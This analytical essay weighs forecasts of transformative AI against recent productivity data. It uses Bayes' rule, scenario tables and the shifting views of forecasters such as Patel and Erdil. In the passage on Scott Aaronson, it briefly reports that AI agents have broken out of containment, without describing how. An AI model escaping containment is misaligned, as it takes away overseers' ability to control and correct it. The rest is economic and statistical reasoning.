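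Research may have caught up with the story too. In the story, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so overall AI progress would be about 1.45 times as fast (0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5). METR's October assessment implies that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, which would be ahead of the story, but the low end of METR's range is only about 1.2, which would be behind it.

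The prediction about jobs is harder to grade. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers, but "turmoil" could mean anything from a bad year for graduates to a collapse in hiring.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a similar forecast in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Automated research would then lead to superintelligence, and eventually to economic growth of 30 percent a year or more.

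For the years before that, *Situational Awareness* forecasts revenue and investment rather than productivity. It also explains why AI's early economic effects might be modest. Fitting today's models into a business takes a lot of tedious work, and Aschenbrenner thought that an AI able to join a company like a remote employee might arrive before firms had finished that work. The value of AI could then jump. This is much the same as the reply that assisting with a job differs from fully automating it, which forecasters made well before the surveys of executives and company pilots that skeptics now cite.

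Aschenbrenner's revenue estimate was too high. He extended a trend in which AI revenue doubled every six months, and suggested that a big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May. If it keeps growing as it did in October, it will pass $100 billion around the end of the year, which would make the estimate about six months early.

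Investment, however, has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. This only partly supports the forecast, because companies can spend heavily on data centers without making their customers more productive. Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong to expect models that anyone can download to fall far behind the best private ones. By mid-2026, downloadable models were only three to six months behind and much cheaper. His prediction about automating an AI researcher's job has another year to come true.

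### Where forecasters expected too much or too little

The AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of the 421 respondents expected rapid change, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If people who expect transformative AI soon routinely exaggerate its economic effects, this group should have overestimated AI revenue.

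Survey respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only a small part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

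They expected too much in other areas. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 percent, but the actual score was about 81 percent. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. *AI 2027* similarly overestimated public attention to AI, which its authors consider their biggest error so far.

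Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that people who expect the same test scores can still disagree about timelines because they interpret the scores differently. Lifland, for example, expects advanced AI much sooner than Ege Erdil does, partly because Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence of how useful AI will be in real work.

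Few of these misses involve output. The clearest exception is the forecast of 8 percent world growth by 2025, which Kokotajlo had rejected. People who thought short timelines required such growth should now expect longer ones, but this miss is no reason to revise the forecast in *AI 2027*.

### What economists and AI experts expect

Most people who have thought about AI's economic effects predict much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the American economy to grow only 2.5 percent a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0 percent in the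 medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

An extra half a point of growth would be valuable, but it would take a very long time to detect. Suppose growth normally varies from year to year by about 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). The margin of error on its average over *n* years is then roughly:

2 × 1.5 ÷ √n

This falls to half a point when *n* is 36. Therefore, even if the median forecast is exactly right, national output would show little sign of an effect until the 2060s.

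Karger and colleagues also asked experts what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that case, the experts expected the economy to grow around 4 percent a year. They expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Growth of 4 percent would be very good by recent standards, but the American economy grew faster in 1999.

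The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, which makes the null result harder to interpret. If AI that outperforms people at much of their work would add only two percentage points to growth, weaker AI should add even less, so ordinary growth is weak evidence of how far away the more capable AI is. It is much more informative to someone who thinks capable AI would transform the economy quickly. Karger and colleagues published their results in March 2026, before AI's recent successes in mathematics, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

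People may also not have worked out what their own views of AI imply. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults for the Anthropic Institute. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They didn't ask about growth. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030.

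When the economists put each person's answers into their model, the median result was 5.3 percent economic growth in 2030, about twice the public's prediction in Karger and colleagues' survey. Some of this difference may come from the model or from the surveys' different samples. But people can easily believe both that AI will soon do most office tasks and that the economy will grow at about its usual rate, without noticing that the two may conflict.

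### When the Anthropic Institute's scenarios separate

The institute uses the same model for its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, which cover most of the range of published forecasts. The modest scenario is close to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. The economists compare the extreme scenario with forecasts such as *AI 2027*. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, it would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

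In the model, AI's share of the economy's work is the share of tasks it can affect multiplied by how often people use it for those tasks. For mid-2026, the economists put these at 14 percent and 10 percent in all three scenarios, so AI does 1.4 percent of the work. Both figures then rise along S-shaped curves, at different speeds in each scenario.

The results tables cover only 2030, but the model's inputs and equations imply approximate values for earlier years:

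| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of work done with AI** | | | |
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| **Output compared with no AI** | | | |
| Start of 2027 | +0.7% | +1.3% | +2.5% |
| Start of 2028 | +0.9% | +2.7% | About +7% |
| Start of 2030 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

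At the start of 2027, output in the extreme scenario is less than 2 percent higher than in the modest one. That difference would be very hard to detect, because economists still disagree about what caused the larger rise in American productivity since 2019.

The statistics for 2027 should be more useful. About four-fifths of the eventual gap between the modest and extreme scenarios opens up after that year, but the extreme scenario implies growth of roughly 6 or 7 percent during 2027, compared with 4.7 percent in the fastest year of the 1990s boom. If the economy grows by 2 or 3 percent in 2027, the extreme scenario will be hard to defend in its present form. Growth in that range wouldn't show whether the modest or the substantial scenario is more accurate, because they imply about 2.2 and 3.3 percent.

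Even the extreme scenario is much slower than *AI 2027*, in which AI is better than the best human at every cognitive task in December 2027. In the extreme scenario, AI does only 7.5 percent of the economy's work in January 2028. Ordinary growth in 2027 would be evidence against the extreme scenario but not necessarily against *AI 2027*, because in *AI 2027* the most capable AI stays inside one company for most of that year.

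The model's starting point is also uncertain. The 14 percent figure comes from data on how people used Claude in late 2025, and the economists describe it as conservative. If AI already does more of the economy's work than they assume, all three paths start too low. Anthropic reports that some outside economists who reviewed the work thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, while others thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment. More than one reviewer suspected that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

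## How far a null result should move a forecast

The most detailed forecasts of early transformative AI did not predict that national productivity would have risen by 2026, so the null result is weaker evidence against them, but not worthless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on new evidence, shows how much it should count.

### Two worked examples

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

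odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if transformative AI is coming, divided by its probability if it isn't.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, or odds of 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.333. The evidence is that measured gains from AI are still small in 2026, which has a probability of 0.95 if transformative AI is not coming by 2030.

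Suppose a forecast gives transformative AI a 25 percent chance, or odds of 0.333, and small gains today have a probability of 0.95 if it isn't coming. If small gains have a probability of 0.7 when it is coming, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74. The odds then fall to 0.246, and the forecast to about 20 percent (0.246 ÷ 1.246). If that probability is only 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.21, the odds fall to 0.070, and the forecast falls to about 7 percent.

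| Probability of small gains if transformative AI is coming | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 20% |
| 0.45 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% |

The 0.95 matters much less than the number in the first column, which accounts for almost all of the dispute. Lowering the 0.95 to 0.8, to allow for an ordinary technology boom like the one computers brought, would leave the two forecasts at about 23 and 8 percent.

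The strong version of the skeptics' conclusion lowers a forecast from 30 percent to 2 percent. To justify that drop, a skeptic would have to be more than 95 percent sure that an approaching transformation would already be visible. The weak version lowers the forecast from 30 to 25 percent and requires the skeptic to be only about 26 percent sure.

### How the premises determine the disputed number

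Let *p* be the chance that very valuable AI would already exist if transformative AI were due by 2030 (the precursor premise). Let *v* be the chance that AI this valuable would already show in measured output (the visibility premise). Then:

probability of small measured gains = 1 − (p × v)

If *p* and *v* are both 0.9, the probability of small gains is 0.19, close to the 0.2 that lowers the forecast to 7 percent. If *p* is 0.6 and *v* is 0.5, the probability is 0.7. One weak premise is enough to undermine the argument, since if *v* is only 0.3, the probability of small gains is at least 0.7 even if very valuable AI certainly exists.

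People who think AI's value will jump when it masters whole jobs argue for a lower *p*, and people who stress delay argue for a lower *v*. Automating AI research first could lower either.

The null-result premise has a different role because it concerns whether the gains have been small. In the 20 percent example, a clear gain would have raised the forecast to 67 percent. A forecaster who is only 95 percent sure that the gains have been small should therefore forecast about 22 percent (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 67).

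Economists' forecasts suggest that *v* may be low even for very capable AI. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a scenario of rapid AI progress an average probability of 14 percent. Even in that scenario, they expected the American economy to grow by only 3.3 percent in 2030, up from 2.4 percent in 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

The "economic skeptics" described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mainly question whether highly capable AI would quickly change the economy, not whether anyone will build it. If they are right, the null result should barely change the forecast of someone who defines transformative AI by what it can do.

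### Why national statistics could miss the effect

Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. From 1988 to 2024, output per hour in American private business outside farming grew an average of 2.0 percent a year, based on the index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025). But it rose 5.5 percent in 2020 and fell 1.6 percent in 2022. The standard deviation of annual growth, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is 1.45 percentage points.

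Averaging several years removes some of this noise. For three years:

standard error = 1.45 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.84 percentage points

About 95 percent of three-year averages should fall within two standard errors of normal growth, or roughly 1.6 points either way. AI would have to add more than that each year to stand out reliably. The true margin is probably a little wider, because the formula treats each year as independent and fast years tend to cluster. TFP growth is steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points in the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for 1988 to 2025, which gives a three-year standard error of 0.62 points.

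The table compares these standard errors with estimates of what AI might add. For the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, it uses GDP growth instead of productivity growth.

| Estimate | Points added to annual growth | Number of standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank research on the euro area | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Modest scenario, 2030 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| American executives' expectations for their firms | 0.75 | 0.9 |
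| Economists' forecast for TFP if AI progresses rapidly, 2030 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Substantial scenario, 2030 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 13.4 | 16 |

Only the last two would clearly show up in a three-year average. Even if AI surpassed people at most work and doubled TFP growth from 1 to 2 percent, as the economists expect, three years of data might not be enough to confirm it.

The early part of an explosive path is also hard to detect. In the extreme scenario, AI has raised output by about 2.5 percent by the start of 2027, or roughly 0.8 points a year over three years. A gain that size has only about a 17 percent chance of pushing the average above the margin, compared with a 2.5 percent chance by luck if AI adds nothing. The probability of a null result is therefore 83 percent on the extreme path and 97.5 percent with no AI effect. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.85, which lowers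 a forecast of 25 percent to only about 22 percent. If an approaching transformation would have added 2 points a year by now, the same null result would lower the forecast to about 10 percent.

Productivity grew by 2.3 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The average of 2.5 percent is half a percentage point above normal, so the recent figures are not even a clean null result. They are consistent with an AI contribution of anywhere from about −1.1 to +2.1 percentage points a year. Some of the growth in 2023 was probably a rebound from the fall in 2022.

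Revisions add to the uncertainty. The first estimate of growth in 2024 was 2.3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised it to 2.7 percent, and its *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives 2.9 percent. The total increase of 0.6 points adds 0.2 points to a three-year average, half of what AI contributes in the modest scenario. Quarterly figures change even more. The bureau first reported annualized growth of 2.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, but later data lowered this to 1.8 percent, according to Trading Economics.

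A forecaster also has to consider which AI the data describe. An average for 2023 to 2025 mostly reflects chatbots and early agents, so the forecaster should ask how likely those models would have been to raise productivity if transformative AI were coming by 2030. When AI improves quickly, models from five or six years before a transformation may add little to productivity. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. The disputed number should therefore be closer to 1 for a study that ends in 2024, such as the Danish one, than for a study of the models released this autumn.

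### If a boom would have counted, so does its absence

If a productivity boom would have raised a forecaster's estimate, the lack of a boom must lower it. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the original estimate has to equal the average of the possible revised estimates, weighted by how likely the forecaster thought each result was.

In the 20 percent example, the forecaster should have given small gains a probability of 0.89 and a boom a probability of 0.11. Small gains lower the forecast by about 5 points, while a boom would have raised it by about 42. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes balance (0.89 × 5 ≈ 0.11 × 42). A forecaster who would have raised the forecast sharply after a boom should therefore lower it when no boom appears, though the reduction can be much smaller.

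The rule applies to skeptics too. A skeptic who would have dismissed a productivity surge as another computer boom, with no bearing on transformative AI, can't now treat flat productivity as evidence against transformative AI.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accuses some skeptics of breaking this rule over AI's abilities. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even conservative computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson has revised his views in response. He objects to people who instead deny that they ever doubted AI could do these things and name a new test, which he expects them to ignore as well once AI passes it.

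The same criticism applies to anyone who responds to each year of flat productivity by postponing the expected boom another year. The best protection is to write down in advance when gains should appear and how much the forecast will change if they don't.

### Why repeated null results add less and less

National statistics, surveys of executives and reviews of company pilots have all found small gains. If each finding had a likelihood ratio of 0.74 and the three were independent, their combined ratio would be about 0.4, and a forecast of 25 percent would fall to about 12 percent.

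But the results may share a cause. If most firms use AI only lightly, all three kinds of study will probably find little, whether or not transformative AI is near. Suppose each study is certain to find little when use is light and has a one-in-four chance of doing so when use is heavy. Suppose also that the chance of use being light today is 60 percent if transformative AI is coming by 2030 and 93 percent if it isn't. Each study alone then has the same probabilities of finding little as in the 20 percent example, 0.7 and 0.95, but all three together lower the forecast only to about 18 percent.

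After three null results, the forecaster is already nearly certain that firms use AI lightly, so further null results from the same kind of study would hardly lower the forecast.

A null result counts for more when it rules out a cause that could also explain other null results. Humlum and Vestergaard found that even daily chatbot users in Denmark earned no more than before, which light use can't explain. But like most of the other studies, theirs covered old models. A null result among firms that relied heavily on the agents of late 2026 would be much stronger evidence.

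### Why a null result weighs most against the nearest dates

If AI were going to transform the economy next year, very valuable AI should almost certainly exist by now, and it would have had to start spreading. A transformation ten years away requires neither. A forecaster should therefore assign a different likelihood to each period, as in this illustrative example:

| When transformative AI arrives | Forecast before | Probability of small gains today | Forecast after |
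|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 0.30 | 2% |
| 2028–2030 | 20% | 0.80 | 18% |
| 2031–2036 | 25% | 0.93 | 26% |
| Later or never | 50% | 0.95 | 54% |

The chance of a transformation in 2027 falls by two-thirds, while the chance for 2028 to 2030 falls by only a tenth. The chance for 2031 to 2036 rises slightly, because the probability taken from the earlier dates moves to later ones. The overall chance by 2030 falls from 25 to 20 percent, as before, but the chance by 2036 falls only from 50 to 46 percent.

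Flat productivity does little to support the argument that transformative AI is decades away. It makes arrival in 2027 look unlikely, but barely helps distinguish arrival in 2035 from arrival in 2060. Even for 2027, it would be weaker evidence if the transformation began inside AI companies, because productivity gains could then stay small until very late.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer forecast

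Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind shows how other evidence can outweigh a null result. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he called AI's inability to keep learning on the job a huge bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.) By November 13, 2026, he expected superintelligence by 2030.

Progress in mathematics shifted Patel's view the most, and he calls it "a really important update." In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem.

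Patel thinks AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works, which they can measure, while mathematicians mainly want to understand concepts, so they value a good new theory more than a long list of proofs. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

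Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. He expects AI to become extremely good at AI research first and to improve at everything else within about a year. On that view, he would expect small gains in the wider economy shortly before superintelligence, so the null result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely move his forecast.

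He doesn't give probabilities for his views before and after. But suppose the mathematics results moved someone from 20 to 60 percent. The odds would have risen from 0.25 to 1.5, so those results would have to be six times as likely if superintelligence were coming by 2030 as if it weren't. Adding the null result, with a ratio of 0.74, would lower the forecast to about 53 percent.

A factor of six is also open to question. If AI could solve well-defined mathematical problems without being able to choose good research questions, the proofs might have been almost as likely in a world where AI research is hard to automate. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply about mathematics, but it is less certain that AI research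 can do without the ability, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended AI research.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw the same mathematical results, and his median date for full automation is still 2040. In his November 27 discussion with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he said the evidence is too weak to show that better AI could keep improving itself many times over with a fixed supply of chips. He gives such self-improvement a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027.

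Erdil expects fast technical progress, including AI by next year that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His timeline also seems to have shortened. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, the opening segment was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades." If "AGI" there meant roughly full automation, his estimate has moved about 15 years closer in 19 months, despite the null result.

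### Which evidence separates the possibilities best

Evidence is most useful when people who expect early transformative AI should predict a different result from people who don't. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by this test, from best to worst, using judgment rather than calculation.

| Rank | Evidence | Expected if transformative AI is near | Expected if it is far off |
|---|---|---|---|
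| 1 | Pace of progress inside AI companies | Keeps accelerating | Speeds up once, then levels off |
| 2 | Whole projects AI completes without help | Success spreads to most office work, and people check less | AI keeps failing at the same kinds of work |
| 3 | Human hours in the simplest office jobs and freelance work | Fall sharply while output holds up | Fall slowly, if at all |
| 4 | AI companies' revenue | Keeps multiplying | Levels off at the size of one large industry |
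| 5 | Results in mathematics and other easily checked fields | Rapid progress | Perhaps rapid progress too |
| 6 | Trials and surveys of AI's uplift for programmers | Large speed-ups | Moderate or large speed-ups |
| 7 | National productivity so far | Little change | Little change |
| 8 | Company pilots and executives' impressions | Mixed results | Mixed results |

Progress inside AI companies comes first because it bears on the research-first route, which the economic data mostly don't capture. It is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check. Completed projects are easier to check and provide a direct test of full automation, but success on well-defined freelance projects may not carry over to ordinary jobs.

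Revenue figures are more up to date than data on human hours, but hours rank higher because they can show whether AI is assisting people or replacing them, which revenue can't. Mathematics ranks in the middle because people can reasonably disagree about how much it has in common with other work, as Patel and Erdil do. METR's trials measured time carefully, but faster programming is compatible with almost any timeline. Company pilots rank last because their results depend so much on how the researchers define success.

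The histories of steam, electricity and computers help a forecaster choose *v*, the chance that valuable AI would already be visible. They are not in the table because they contain no data on today's AI.

National productivity could soon move up the ranking. Korinek and colleagues think it may become clearer within a year or two which of their scenarios is closest to reality. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth rises by at least 4 percentage points. If productivity growth rose that much in 2027, that single year's figure would be nearly three standard deviations above normal.
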